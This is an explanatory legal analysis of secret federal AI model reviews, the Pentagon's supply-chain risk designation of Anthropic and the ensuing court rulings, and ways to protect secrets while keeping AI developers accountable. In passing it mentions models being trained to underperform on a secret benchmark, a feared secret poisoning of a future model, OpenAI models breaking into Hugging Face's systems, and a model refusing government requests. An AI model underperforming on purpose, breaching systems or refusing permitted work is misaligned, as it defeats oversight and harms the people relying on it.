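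The review's voluntary form also makes it harder to challenge in court. Judges can usually review an agency's action only if it is a final decision that affects someone's rights or duties. Lutnick's letter threatening Anthropic with penalties gave Legion an action to challenge. When OpenAI agreed to officials' request to limit a release, its customers lost access in much the same way, but a judge might conclude that OpenAI had made the decision.

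Under the Freedom of Information Act, an agency that fails to publish a rule it was legally required to publish can't use that rule against someone who had no actual notice of it. Developers that attended the August briefing had notice, but the rejected security company probably did not. This protection would not apply if the rule was properly classified.

In an injury suit, a court could use the framework as a measure of reasonable care, as courts do with other voluntary standards. If the framework calls for developers to monitor covered models for hacking and a developer didn't, the victim's lawyer would want to show the jury that provision. But only the government and the participating companies have read the framework.

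Still, an exemption from public records law does not automatically keep a document out of a lawsuit. The victim could request the developer's copy in discovery, and a judge could order the developer to produce it on condition that the lawyers keep it confidential. Business secrets alone would probably not prevent this, but the government could try to withhold classified pages by claiming the state secrets privilege.

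Plaintiffs do not have the unpublished federal review, but they do have system cards, the reports that developers publish about a model's tests and risks. Business Law Today's *Show Me Your System Cards* describes how plaintiffs in suits such as *Raine v. OpenAI* use these cards to show what the company knew, while companies use them to show that their safeguards were adequate. Because the cards are public, each side can check the other's quotations.

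A developer could also use the secret review in its own defense. Suppose a criminal uses a covered model to shut down a hospital's network, and the family of a patient who died sues the developer for negligence. The developer tells the jury that the government had the model for 30 days and raised no objection. The family would want to know whether the testers tried this kind of attack, whether they tested the version released to the public, and whether they recommended changes, but the jury won't hear the answers if they are classified.

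A judge could deal with this by excluding the evidence as more misleading than helpful, or by letting the developer mention the review only if the family can see the results. The second solution works badly when the developer is willing to share the results but the government forbids it. Another problem is that the developer knows how its review went and will mention it only if it went well, so a family whose case would benefit from a bad result may never learn about it.

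Anthropic made a version of this argument publicly in its June 12 statement, which cited thousands of hours of testing by the US government and others as evidence that Fable's safeguards were strong. The directive is a fairly good rebuttal, since the same government had just restricted the model over a suspected weakness in those safeguards. The review would in any case be poor evidence in a suit over a chatbot's advice to a suicidal teenager, because the benchmark measures hacking.

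Secrecy also makes it harder to learn from accidents. After OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face's systems in July, OpenAI published a 37-page report on August 26. The same day, METR and Redwood Research, another independent research group, published their own analysis of about 1,300 transcripts, which found that roughly 700 AI agents had taken part. Protect Democracy argues in its complaint that researchers trying to prevent a repeat can't tell whether the federal review tests for this kind of failure, or whether the safeguards they recommend conflict with what the government asks for.

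### Reasons to keep the review secret

The White House declined to comment to Axios on its plan to keep the framework private, so the order and the October letter are the main sources for its reasons. The case for a secret benchmark is strong. If developers knew the test questions, they could train a model to do badly on them to avoid review, and foreign hackers could learn which abilities the NSA considers most dangerous. A public list of trusted partners would show attackers which organizations have a powerful hacking tool that others lack.

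These reasons apply much less to the procedure. An attacker gains little from knowing who decides whether a model is covered, how a developer can object, or what legal authority the government relies on. Some pages may contain technical details worth protecting, but the government has claimed that it can't release any of the seven pages and has not publicly explained why.

Withholding is easier to justify when the secret is itself a method of attack. Suppose a developer testing an unreleased model finds a mathematical weakness in the cryptography that protects online banking. If it published the method, anyone who could repeat the work might read customers' data or forge their digital signatures before banks could replace the vulnerable systems.

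The developer could still tell the public that a weakness exists, how urgent the threat is and which other standards are safe, so that banks would know what to do without knowing how the attack works. It could also let outside experts confirm the finding in private. The reason for secrecy would weaken as banks switched to a safe standard, although attackers might still be able to decrypt data they had copied earlier.

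## The Pentagon's supply-chain risk designation of Anthropic

In March 2026, the Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk under two statutes to shut it out of military work, after the company refused to drop two limits on how the military could use Claude. About three months later, the Commerce Department used different security powers to force Anthropic to withdraw two models. Anthropic challenged the Pentagon's designations in two courts. It won in California in August and lost in Washington in September.

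### The two conditions and the ultimatum

The Pentagon had trusted Anthropic before the designation. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) recounts that defense and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024, and that Anthropic received a top secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting. In July 2025 the Pentagon gave Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. Anthropic's policy for military customers allowed offensive cyber operations and the analysis of foreign intelligence, but it had always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which a weapon finds and attacks targets without a human decision.

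That fall the two sides discussed putting Claude on the military's GenAI.mil portal. The Pentagon wanted to replace all of Anthropic's restrictions with a clause allowing "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of the restrictions but kept those two. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, told Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, that Claude could not yet reliably control lethal weapons on its own, and that existing law did not account for what AI could do with information about Americans. On January 9, Secretary of War Pete Hegseth ordered officials to put "any lawful use" language in every AI contract.

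The US military's capture of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, on January 3 made the dispute worse. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) describes media reports in the court record that Anthropic had raised concerns with Palantir about its technology's role in the operation. Michael wrote that the episode made him doubt whether Anthropic would keep its software working. Anthropic suggested that he had misunderstood, and Amodei told the Pentagon that the company had no objection to that use of its technology.

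Hegseth met Amodei on February 24. He called Anthropic's concerns "understandable" but gave the company until 5 p.m. on February 27 to accept the clause. If it refused, he threatened to designate it a supply-chain risk or perhaps invoke the Defense Production Act to force it to comply. Amodei refused publicly on February 26. The next afternoon President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. Hegseth then announced on social media that no company doing business with the military could do any business with Anthropic.

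Michael then finished a four-page memo justifying the designation on March 2, and Hegseth signed the formal determination on March 3. Anthropic received notice on March 4. That same morning Michael emailed Amodei about the draft contract and wrote, "I think we are very close here." They did not reach a deal, and Anthropic filed both suits on March 9.

### Why there were two courts

Each statute lets the Pentagon exclude a technology supplier on security grounds, but they define the risk differently and lead to different courts.

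| | Section 3252 of title 10 | Section 4713 of title 41 |
|---|---|---|
| Original concern | Attacks on military networks through global supply chains | Risky information technology at federal agencies |
| Who might cause harm | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
| What they might do | Sabotage a system, maliciously add unwanted functions, or "otherwise subvert" it | Sabotage a product, maliciously add unwanted functions, extract data, or "otherwise manipulate" it |
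| Notice to the company | The statute does not require it in advance | Required in advance, unless an urgent national security interest justifies delay |
| Where to challenge it | An ordinary federal trial court | Only the federal appeals court in Washington, within 60 days |

Both statutes require a written finding that excluding the supplier is necessary to protect national security and that "less intrusive measures are not reasonably available". Section 3252 also requires the secretary to tell congressional committees which less intrusive measures he considered and why they would not work.

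The D.C. Circuit's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026) explains that section 4713 comes from the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018, which allows only that court to review actions under it. Anthropic therefore had to challenge the section 4713 designation there. It challenged the section 3252 designation, Trump's order and Hegseth's ban on commercial dealings in a federal trial court in San Francisco.

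On March 26 Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco suspended the measures challenged in her court, but on April 8 the D.C. Circuit refused to suspend the other designation. Acting Attorney General Todd Blanche called the D.C. Circuit's decision "a resounding victory for military readiness", according to Fox News' *US military confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’ in Iran conflict*.

### What counts as a supply-chain risk

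Lin ruled on August 27 that Anthropic did not fit section 3252's definition of a supply-chain risk. She read the law as covering covert acts by an adversary, such as hiding malicious code in a product, and found that openly refusing a contract term was not such an act.

Michael had warned in his memo that Anthropic could disable Claude or change its behavior in the middle of a military operation. Anthropic submitted evidence that this was impossible because, once the Pentagon deploys a model, the company can't see the military's prompts, alter the model or shut it off. To change Claude, Anthropic has to train a new version, which the Pentagon tests before using. The government did not dispute this and argued instead that Anthropic might secretly "poison" a future version. Lin found nothing to suggest that it would.

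On September 25 the D.C. Circuit voted 2–1 to uphold the section 4713 designation. Judge Gregory Katsas, joined by Judge Neomi Rao, read "manipulate" to mean skillfully arrange or control, and "deny" to mean decline to allow. Katsas wrote that the definition "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it", so Anthropic could fit it without ill intent because it trains Claude to decline certain tasks.

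A practical argument supports this reading. If a model refuses an order during a battle, the soldiers relying on it are in the same danger whether its developer intended sabotage or acted on conscience. Anthropic may be unable to change a deployed model, but the majority wrote that the Pentagon "cannot utilize AI systems that remain trapped in amber". The Pentagon will want new versions, and Anthropic decides how to train them.

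Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, arguing that "manipulate" takes its meaning from the words around it, such as "sabotage" and "maliciously", and so covers only deliberate and deceptive subversion. CCIA, a technology trade association that supported Anthropic in court, endorses her view in *D.C. Circuit's Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026). It says the majority turned a defense against foreign espionage into a way to coerce suppliers.

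The dissent's reading seems more natural. Under the majority's reading, a mapping company whose software stops working when a license expires might also "manipulate" its product to "deny" its use. The Pentagon would still have to find that excluding the company was necessary for national security, but the definition itself would cover nearly every supplier. The majority's reading does have some support in the text, because Congress wrote "any person" in 2018 where the older law had "an adversary", and it attached "maliciously" to only one of the listed acts.

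The judges also disagreed about the significance of a 2025 incident in which Claude refused some requests from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. The majority treated such refusals as evidence that Anthropic's restrictions could interfere with government work. Lin pointed out that the agency was using the ordinary commercial model, not the version for national security customers, and that Anthropic had worked to fix the problem. According to Lin, the two limits on military use existed only in the contract, and Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing them.

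### How much deference the Pentagon was due

In its April order, the D.C. Circuit weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against having judges manage the military's AI supply during an active conflict (quoted in the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*). The court took a similar approach in September, when the majority held that the president and the secretary "must determine how best to balance the competing risks" (Stanciuc, 2026, *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic*).

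Courts have strong reason to defer to the government on whether a model is dependable enough for war, because judges have no good way to test that and a mistake could kill people. At the May hearing, Katsas worried that Claude was unpredictable, and Rao called it "a fundamental black box", according to Bloomberg's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. But the government conceded in California that Claude was no riskier in this respect than any other AI model, so unpredictability is a reason for caution with every developer, including the ones replacing Anthropic.

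Lin accepted that she owed the Pentagon deference but found little reasoning to defer to. Hegseth announced his decision before anyone wrote the memo supporting it. Pentagon rules require a risk assessment from the under secretary for intelligence, but the assessment came from Michael, who was negotiating with Anthropic at the time. The record contained no discussion of milder measures, and Hegseth's letters to Congress didn't describe any.

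The government was also still seeking Anthropic's help. Lin cited reports that the National Security Agency had begun using Mythos, Anthropic's newest model, and found this hard to reconcile with a real fear of sabotage. The government submitted no evidence to explain the apparent contradiction, though it could reasonably argue that a model may be useful for finding software flaws but unsuitable for running weapons.

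Another dispute is whether the Pentagon needed such a drastic power. Lin emphasized that it could simply have stopped buying Claude. Notice & Comment, a blog on administrative law, likewise contrasts the "rarely used" 2018 statute with ordinary procurement channels. The D.C. Circuit majority answered that contractors had built Claude into their own products, that checking each use would bring delay and expense, and that Hegseth could choose "a clean break".

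Lin thought ordinary rules on subcontractors could deal with this problem, and quoted one that limits subcontracts with companies the government has excluded. But that rule exempts commercially available off-the-shelf products, and Anthropic could argue that the standard version of Claude is one. The Pentagon's concern about contractors was therefore more reasonable than her ruling suggests, although Michael had not mentioned it in his memo.

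### When Anthropic should have received notice

Anthropic learned from social media that it was losing its federal business. Lin held that this violated its constitutional right to due process, because the government had publicly branded it a security threat and barred it from competing for contracts without first hearing its side. She saw no emergency, because the government had offered no evidence that Anthropic could interfere with a deployed model, and the Pentagon controls when it deploys new ones. An earlier hearing might also have made a difference, because Anthropic could have used it to correct the mistaken belief that it could switch Claude off.

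The D.C. Circuit considered only the section 4713 designation. The Pentagon had claimed urgency to skip advance notice, then sent Anthropic its supporting materials on March 19. Anthropic responded, and on June 3 Hegseth refused to reconsider. The majority held that the need to act quickly justified hearing from Anthropic only after the designation. It also held that any violation of the statute's notice rule was harmless because Anthropic had since made its case unsuccessfully.

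The Pentagon had Anthropic's technical evidence by June and still did not change its mind, which supports the majority's view that earlier notice would have made no difference. But Hegseth had told the public in February, "This decision is final," and by June he was defending it in two courts. Officials may find it much easier to change a decision before they announce it.

The D.C. Circuit had been stricter with the Pentagon in August, when it held that officials should have disclosed their unclassified evidence to Hesai Technology and let the company respond before labeling it a Chinese military company. Lin relied on that ruling. But the D.C. Circuit left Hesai's label in place while the Pentagon reconsidered, so a company can win a challenge over notice and still be blacklisted.

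### Retaliation or a contract dispute

The First Amendment forbids the government to punish a company for its speech. The D.C. Circuit majority agreed that the amendment protected Anthropic's advocacy on AI safety and that the exclusion harmed the company, but found that the advocacy had not caused the exclusion. Reason's *Anthropic’s “Supply Chain Risk” Designation Stemmed from Its Refusing to Agree* (2026) reproduces the majority's reasoning. Anthropic had campaigned for AI safeguards since its founding, and the Pentagon gave it a contract anyway. Negotiations continued after Amodei published an essay in January calling for limits on AI weapons, and the Pentagon excluded the company only when it rejected the clause.

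Lin looked at much the same events and found retaliation. Anthropic's restrictions had been in place for two years without causing alarm, so in her view they could not explain the sudden punishment. Michael said in his memo the risk had increased when Anthropic began engaging "in an increasingly hostile manner through the press". Hegseth accused the company of "arrogance" and "corporate virtue-signaling". Henderson did not address retaliation because she had already concluded that the statute did not authorize the exclusion.

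The dates do not show whether the refusal or the criticism prompted the designation, because Amodei rejected the clause and criticized the Pentagon's position in the same public statement. Michael's email about being "very close" to a deal is also ambiguous. Lin took it as a sign that Michael did not really consider Anthropic a threat, but it also fits the majority's account, in which the refused clause was the only problem and agreeing on it would have solved it. The government weakened that account in California by arguing that Anthropic might secretly alter its models whatever the contract said.

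The courts reviewed different measures, which makes their rulings easier to reconcile. A disagreement over military uses could explain why the Pentagon excluded Claude from its own systems, but not why Trump also banned Claude from agencies with no military role, or why Hegseth told contractors to end even their civilian business with Anthropic. The government conceded that no statute authorized Hegseth's order to the contractors. The evidence of retaliation is therefore much stronger for these wider measures than for the exclusion that the D.C. Circuit upheld.

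### Where the cases stand

Lin permanently blocked the measures before her, but she rejected Anthropic's separate claim that Trump had exceeded his constitutional powers and ruled for several agencies that had taken only temporary steps or none. Her decision does not require the Pentagon to buy Claude. The Justice Department did not immediately respond to a question about an appeal, according to FedScoop's *Trump administration attempts to punish, ban Anthropic were unlawful, judge rules* (2026).

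The D.C. Circuit said it had "no quarrel" with Lin's reading of the narrower statute, so both rulings can stand. Civilian agencies may use Claude, and defense contractors may use it in their other business, but the Pentagon can bar Claude from its own systems and from its contractors' work for the military.

On October 13 Anthropic asked all the active judges of the D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc* (Frazier, 2026) criticizes the majority for relying on a dictionary when the law's legislative history points to a different kind of threat. *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* (Morse, 2026) predicts that the full court will probably take the case, because it has reversed panels that sided with the executive in three major cases since 2018. Three cases are a small sample, however, and courts grant few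 requests for full-court rehearing. The request was still pending when Morse wrote on November 20.

### Military control and injured outsiders

Judges' deference to the executive branch on national security has helped contractors, as when the men who sued Jeppesen over CIA flights lost without a trial. In Anthropic's case, it helped the government defeat a contractor. A developer can't count on deference for protection, because the executive branch can support it in one case and oppose it in another.

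The dispute was about whether the Pentagon or Anthropic should decide how the military uses Claude. Both had good arguments, the Pentagon that elected leaders and their appointees should make military decisions, and Anthropic that a company may decline to sell a product for work it considers unsafe. Accepting either argument would not give a legal remedy to people injured by the product.

If a military user let Claude choose a target and the strike killed a bystander, only Anthropic could claim breach of contract under the company's terms. Under an "all lawful uses" clause, Anthropic would have no such claim either if the strike was lawful. In both cases, the bystander's family would need its own claim against the developer or the government.

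Some evidence from this dispute could matter in such a suit. Anthropic could repeat that it could not see how the military used Claude or intervene. The family could answer with Amodei's warnings that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous weapons, which would help show that the company knew of the danger. If a developer had stayed quiet to keep its contracts, the family would have less evidence that it knew.

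A developer that accepted the clause under threat would have difficulty blaming the government for what followed under *Hencely*, the Supreme Court's 2026 decision on military contractors. The difficulty is that the clause permits any lawful use of a model but does not direct the developer to design it in a particular way.

### Whether the threat discourages criticism

The designation gave developers a financial reason to avoid a public fight with the Pentagon. Anthropic estimated that the full set of measures would cost it several billion dollars in 2026 and 50 to 100 percent of its revenue from defense contractors and similar customers. More than a hundred business customers contacted the company with concerns. One partner with a multimillion-dollar contract switched to a competitor's model for its work with the Food and Drug Administration, which is unrelated to defense.

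Henderson warned that any company that replaced Anthropic would also have to accept the secretary's demands or risk a designation. Trade associations told Lin that their members feared similar treatment, and 38 employees of AI companies said the measures would discourage professional debate about AI's risks. When Lin asked whether the government could end a contract solely to stop criticism of the president, the government's lawyer would not answer yes or no.

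This evidence shows more clearly that people were afraid than that anyone kept quiet. The people who described the danger were also speaking publicly against the government, and Anthropic refused the ultimatum, sued and kept defending its position. Lin had to decide whether the measures would discourage "a person of ordinary firmness" from speaking, and the government did not dispute that they would. That test does not require proof that anyone kept quiet.

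Other developers accepted lawful-use terms in their classified agreements with the Pentagon, but they may have been willing to do so even without the designation. Hegseth had told Amodei beforehand that other suppliers had never raised Anthropic's concerns. Employees of OpenAI and Google filed a brief supporting Anthropic in the D.C. Circuit, but only in their personal capacities. The opinion lists neither company as a supporter in its own name, which could reflect fear of the Pentagon or reluctance to help a competitor.

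## Ways to protect secrets and keep companies answerable

Courts and inspectors can often examine secret evidence without publishing it. But legislators designed most of the existing methods to control the government, so the methods don't always help someone a private company has injured.

| Device | Does an injured person get paid? | Does the company change its conduct? | Does the public learn what happened? |
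|---|---|---|---|
| Substitutes for secrets in a criminal trial | Only if the judge orders restitution | Probably, after a conviction | Most of it |
| British closed hearings | Sometimes, usually by settlement | No record yet of a victim suing a company | Little |
| State Secrets Protection Act (proposed) | More often than now | Perhaps, if more suits survive | Somewhat more than now |
| Inspectors general | No | Sometimes, through the agency that hired it | A redacted report, perhaps years later |
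| Congressional committees | Only if their findings support a lawsuit | Sometimes, through budgets and hearings | If the committee publishes |
| Cleared auditors | No | Probably, if a customer or regulator acts on the findings | A summary |
| Whistleblower channels | No | Sometimes | Rarely |
| Contract clauses | They can keep a claim alive | Yes, if the government enforces them | Only if the contract requires publication |

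### Substitutes for secret evidence in criminal trials

In the 1970s, defendants who knew government secrets could discourage prosecution by threatening to reveal them in court, a tactic known as graymail. Congress responded with the Classified Information Procedures Act of 1980. Under the act, the defendant must say before trial which secrets the defense expects to use, and the judge decides in a closed hearing which ones are relevant. The government can then offer a redacted document, a summary, or a statement admitting what the secret would prove. The judge must accept the substitute if it gives the defendant "substantially the same ability" to present a defense.

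Suppose prosecutors charge a developer with lying about a model's hacking abilities, and a low score on a classified benchmark would support the developer's defense. The government could admit that the model scored below the official threshold without revealing the questions or the score.

Sometimes no substitute for classified evidence is good enough. Prosecutors accused Joseph Fernandez, a former CIA station chief in Costa Rica, of lying to investigators about secret arms shipments to Nicaraguan rebels. The attorney general refused to let him use classified information that the judge considered essential to his defense, so the judge dismissed the case in 1989. A developer with classified contracts might escape prosecution in the same way.

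The Act does not cover civil suits, and Congress could not simply extend it to them. It works in prosecutions because the government brought the case, so a judge can make prosecutors choose between disclosing the secret and giving up the charges. When a family sues a developer, the government usually has no claim that a judge could dismiss. Ruling against the developer instead would be unfair if only the government can release the secret, so the family has to go without the evidence.

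Other parts of the American system add to the problem. The state secrets privilege is absolute once a judge upholds it. Judges sometimes release redacted documents, but Elsea and Liu report that some consider even that too risky. The executive branch decides who gets a security clearance. The Constitution guarantees a jury in most federal suits for damages, so a judge can't settle the case alone after reading the secret files.

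Senators Edward Kennedy, Arlen Specter and Patrick Leahy tried to bring some of the procedure used in criminal cases into civil courts with the State Secrets Protection Act of 2008. The bill would have required judges to read the evidence itself before upholding the privilege, and to order an unclassified substitute where one was possible. Judges could have dismissed a suit only after finding that no substitute would work and that the case could not fairly continue. Committees in both houses approved versions in 2008 and 2009, but neither house voted on one, and later versions also failed.

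The bill would have helped plaintiffs like the Stark families, who had one of their suits end before discovery. Its strongest penalty would have made the government lose the disputed point if it refused to provide a substitute, but only in suits against the government. Someone suing a developer would have gotten a more careful review by the judge and perhaps a summary.

### Closed hearings in Britain

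Britain lets a judge decide a civil case using evidence that one side never sees. Before 2013, ministers could keep secret evidence out of a case, but then neither side could use it. The UK Supreme Court held in 2011 that judges could not hold a closed trial of an ordinary damages claim unless Parliament allowed it. Parliament allowed such trials in the Justice and Security Act 2013.

Under the Act, the government gives the secret material to the judge and to a special advocate, a security-cleared lawyer who represents the interests of the excluded party. The advocate can argue that the government should disclose more, and can challenge the evidence in the closed hearing. After reading the secret material, the advocate needs permission to discuss the case with the excluded party. The judge often writes both an open and a closed judgment.

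The Ministry of Justice's *Independent report on the operation of closed material procedure* (2022), by the retired judge Duncan Ouseley, concluded that closed hearings had allowed nearly all the cases that used them to proceed. Without them, many would have stopped or settled because the government could not have presented its defense. Closed hearings also helped claimants such as Campaign Against Arms Trade, which won an appeal over arms exports to Saudi Arabia because closed evidence undermined the usual presumption that officials had acted properly.

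Damages claims are the closest comparison to a suit against an AI developer, and their record is weaker. One of the Act's main purposes was to let the government defend such claims at trial, but the government had not done so in any of the cases Ouseley listed, which began between 2013 and 2018. Most settled after the lawyers knew what the government might have to disclose, but before it disclosed anything publicly. The claimants had to decide whether to accept an offer without knowing how strong their case was.

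Ouseley recommended letting special advocates attend settlement talks. The UK government's *Closed material procedure* (2024) rejected the idea, arguing that the talks concern only open matters and are held in rooms unsuitable for discussing secrets. The objection about rooms is practical, but the argument about open matters overlooks how much the closed evidence affects a claim's value.

Abu Zubaydah, the Guantanamo detainee whose request for testimony the US Supreme Court blocked in 2022, also sued the British government over its intelligence agencies' alleged complicity in his torture. His case went into the closed procedure and settled in July 2025, with Britain agreeing to pay a "substantial sum" (Associated Press, *UK agrees to pay ‘substantial sum’ to settle lawsuit by Guantanamo detainee*, 2026). The National (2026) reported that the amount was secret and that the Foreign Office would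 neither confirm nor deny intelligence matters. He received compensation, but the public learned very little about what British officials had done.

The procedure also depends on advocates whom the government can't intimidate. Rachel Toney had been one of Zubaydah's special advocates and was now acting in a similar suit by another detainee, Abu Faraj al-Libi, where she used her notes from the first case to argue successfully for wider disclosure. The judge in al-Libi's case, Chamberlain (2026), writes in *Al-Libi v Home Office & others* that intelligence officials then pressed for the return of the Zubaydah files. Toney wanted to keep them until the next hearing and said she might ask the judge for permission. A lawyer for MI6, the foreign intelligence service, wrote that the agency was considering reporting her to her vetting officer or professional regulator.

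On January 20, 2026, Toney emailed officials to ask them to come later in the week, but the officer in charge had already left and did not see the message. His team took the files from her safe and deleted a folder from her secure laptop. The government returned the material after a hearing in February, and its chief lawyer apologized for "a collective failure". Chamberlain found that the urgency came directly from Toney's use of the files in al-Libi's case, but did not find that the intelligence officers had acted improperly in asking for the files back.

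He also concluded that special advocates need permission from the court or the government to use closed documents from one case in another. This could matter if several people sued over the same AI model. An advocate who learned from a closed document in the first suit that the developer had ignored a dangerous test result could not use that document in the second without permission.

Closed cases are slow and need specialist lawyers, who are scarce. *Secret courts in crisis* (Rozenberg, 2024) reported that a majority of special advocates, 25 in all, were refusing new cases until the government gave them better support. In one wrongful arrest suit in Northern Ireland, the police applied for closed hearings in January 2016, and the claimants' cases were dismissed in 2025.

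The Ministry of Justice's *Report on the use of closed material procedure* (2026) shows that ministers made all 13 applications for closed hearings in the year to June 2025, although any party may apply. In three of the cases it lists, companies, including the chipmaker Nexperia, challenged government orders under a law on investment and national security. A developer in a dispute like Anthropic's could use the procedure in the same way. But none of the listed damages claims is against a company, so it is hard to say how well closed hearings would serve someone injured by a military supplier.

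### Deeks's case for stand-ins

Most secret uses of AI will never reach a court. In *The Double Black Box* (2025), the law professor Ashley Deeks asks who else could check them. Classification already hides national security decisions from the public. AI adds a second black box, because even a model's developers often can't explain why it produced a particular answer. In a Just Security essay of the same name summarizing the book, Deeks argues that this will make it harder to tell whether an operation was lawful or wise, and who was responsible for an error.

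Congress might not know why an AI-powered weapon failed, or that analysts used AI to write an important intelligence report, and so might not know what to investigate. Government lawyers may struggle to trace a model's training data, especially when a private contractor trained the model. These examples come from Patel's (2025) book review, *Peering into the ‘Double Black Box’ of National Security and AI*.

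Deeks wants people with access to secret systems to check them on the public's behalf. Traditionally, Congress, the courts, government lawyers, inspectors general and whistleblowers have played this role. Her earlier article *Secrecy Surrogates* (2020) added technology companies, states and cities, and foreign allies, which have some influence over the government because it needs their expertise or cooperation. She also proposes a law, modeled on the covert action statute, that would require the president to approve high-risk uses of AI. Congress would receive reports, and an independent board with access to classified information could review the systems.

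Patel doubts that legislators have the expertise to use such reports. Covert operations are distinct events, but an AI system may run all day and contribute to thousands of decisions, so Congress would have to define which ones to report. She also wants officials to review secret documents for release. Congress already requires this for the surveillance court's important rulings, and the public has learned from the redacted versions how some programs work.

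Technology companies are the least convincing stand-ins. Patel points out that AI companies have promoted military AI and warned against regulation, and that Deeks herself acknowledges they might misrepresent how reliable their systems are. Anthropic tried to limit military uses of its model, and the Pentagon replaced the company. A company can restrain the government only if the government can't easily replace it, and companies have little reason to expose their own mistakes.

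Deeks is mainly concerned with holding the government to account, and she does not expect any one stand-in to provide enough oversight. "None of them is perfect, none provides comprehensive oversight," she said in a lecture reported in *Accountability Within the Double Black Box* (Handrinos, 2026). A developer's failures need separate attention, because an agency could follow every rule and still deploy a badly built model.

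### Inspectors general and congressional committees

Inspectors general investigate waste, fraud and abuse in federal agencies. Their staff can hold clearances, read secret contracts and subpoena a contractor's records. In 2002 former NSA employees complained to the Pentagon's inspector general about Trailblazer, a costly system that the contractor SAIC was helping to build for analyzing intercepted communications. The inspector general's 2004 report criticized the program, and the NSA abandoned it in 2006. The report became public only in 2011, with heavy redactions.

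An inspector general can recommend that an agency stop using a dangerous model, but can't order the developer to compensate anyone. The defense secretary can halt an inquiry by the Pentagon's inspector general for national security reasons, but must explain the decision to Congress. In January 2025 President Trump fired the Pentagon's inspector general and more than a dozen others. A judge later found the firings unlawful but did not reinstate the inspectors general.

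Congressional committees have more freedom to publish. In December 2014 the Senate Intelligence Committee released a 500-page summary, approximately, of its inquiry into the CIA's secret prisons. The committee reported that the agency had paid $81 million to a company run by two psychologists who helped devise the interrogations. Zubaydah later sought testimony from these same contractors.

Two former detainees and the family of a man who had died in custody sued the psychologists in 2015, relying heavily on the summary. The government withheld some evidence but did not ask the judge to dismiss the case, and the psychologists settled in 2017 for an undisclosed amount. The published findings gave the plaintiffs an official account of what the contractors did, which the men in *Jeppesen* had lacked. But the settlement came years after the program ended, and taxpayers may have paid part of it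 because the CIA had promised in 2007 to indemnify the company.

The inquiry took more than five years, during which CIA employees improperly searched files on the committee's computers. A committee also needs a majority willing to investigate. Senator Warren could ask the Pentagon for its eight classified AI agreements, but a single senator can't issue a subpoena.

### Auditors with security clearances

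Auditors could examine developers regularly, before anyone gets hurt. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes that independent experts check whether developers' claims about safety and security are true. Auditors would see a model's internals and records of its training and of how managers made safety decisions, and could interview staff. They might read the most sensitive material only on the company's premises. Boards, and in some cases regulators, would get the full report, and the public would get a summary or redacted version.

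One proposal for auditing frontier AI developers defines four levels of assurance. The first matches the best current practice, in which auditors rely heavily on what the company tells them. The second, the proposal's near-term goal for the leading developers, requires more access and covers the company as a whole. The top two levels are not yet feasible. At the highest, auditors could rule out significant deception by the company. An audit would expire when its assumptions stopped being true, for example after a major change to the model.

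Brundage and colleagues want especially strong audit requirements in defense procurement, among other areas. Auditors of a classified model would need clearances, which the government can deny or withdraw. The threat to report Toney to her vetting officer shows how depending on the government for clearance could discourage a persistent auditor. A possible safeguard would be to let an official outside the agency whose model is being audited decide on the clearance.

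Auditors with security clearances can examine secret records but may still lack independence. The Pentagon's Defense Contract Audit Agency already uses cleared auditors to check what contractors charge, including on secret programs. In 2008 congressional investigators found that some of the agency's supervisors had dropped findings or changed conclusions without enough evidence, and that contractors had improperly influenced some audits.

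Payment can compromise an auditor too, and under Illinois's audit law developers will choose and pay their own auditors. Brundage and colleagues recommend a body to accredit and discipline auditors, limits on moving between auditing and the industry, and research into other ways to pay for audits. Illinois also can't force anyone to show an auditor classified files. Its audits could still reveal poor practices that affect a military model, because the same company trains both the military and civilian versions.

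An audit can help a plaintiff, even though it doesn't compensate anyone. If the public summary describes a developer's repeated failure to fix weak containment, the plaintiff's lawyer knows what to ask for in discovery. The developer may therefore want to keep audit findings out of court.

### Whistleblowers who know secrets

An engineer with a clearance can't legally take classified evidence of a dangerous model to a journalist or a victim's lawyer. Employees of intelligence contractors can take an "urgent concern" to an inspector general, who has 14 days to decide whether it is credible. The complaint can then go to the congressional intelligence committees. Since 2018, the law has protected these employees against reprisals. Separate laws protect employees of most defense contractors who report a danger to public safety related to their contract.

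Using the approved channels does not always protect people from investigation or prosecution. In 2007 FBI agents searched the homes of several people who had complained about Trailblazer. Thomas Drake, an NSA official who had helped the inspector general, later faced charges under the Espionage Act. He had also been in contact with a newspaper reporter but denied giving her classified information. In 2011, after the judge ruled on classified evidence under the Classified Information Procedures Act, prosecutors withdrew some of it. They dropped the serious charges, and Drake pleaded guilty to a misdemeanor.

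Employees of AI developers who see a danger in a commercial model may be afraid to speak because of a confidentiality agreement, even if their work is unclassified and unconnected to any federal contract. The Senate Judiciary Committee's *Support Grows for AI Whistleblower Protection Act* cites such agreements as the reason for a bill by Senator Chuck Grassley, which 22 organizations supported. California already protects some employees who assess catastrophic risks, but not everyone who might notice one.

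The US Senate's *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (2025) would forbid employers to retaliate against people who report AI security vulnerabilities or violations. Senator Grassley and five other senators from both parties introduced the bill on May 15, 2025, and it went to the Senate's health and labor committee the same day. Legisletter's *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* showed no further action as of June 2026. Protection from retaliation would not let cleared employees reveal classified information to the public, so they would still need to use the official channels.

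### Clauses that leave responsibility with the developer

The government could prevent some disputes by stating in its contracts that the developer remains liable to people its model injures, except where the government knowingly required the feature that caused the injury. Such a clause would largely restate *Hencely* and *Boyle*, but it would make it harder for a developer to argue that vague instructions had transferred responsibility to the government. Victims could enforce the clause themselves only if the contract said so.

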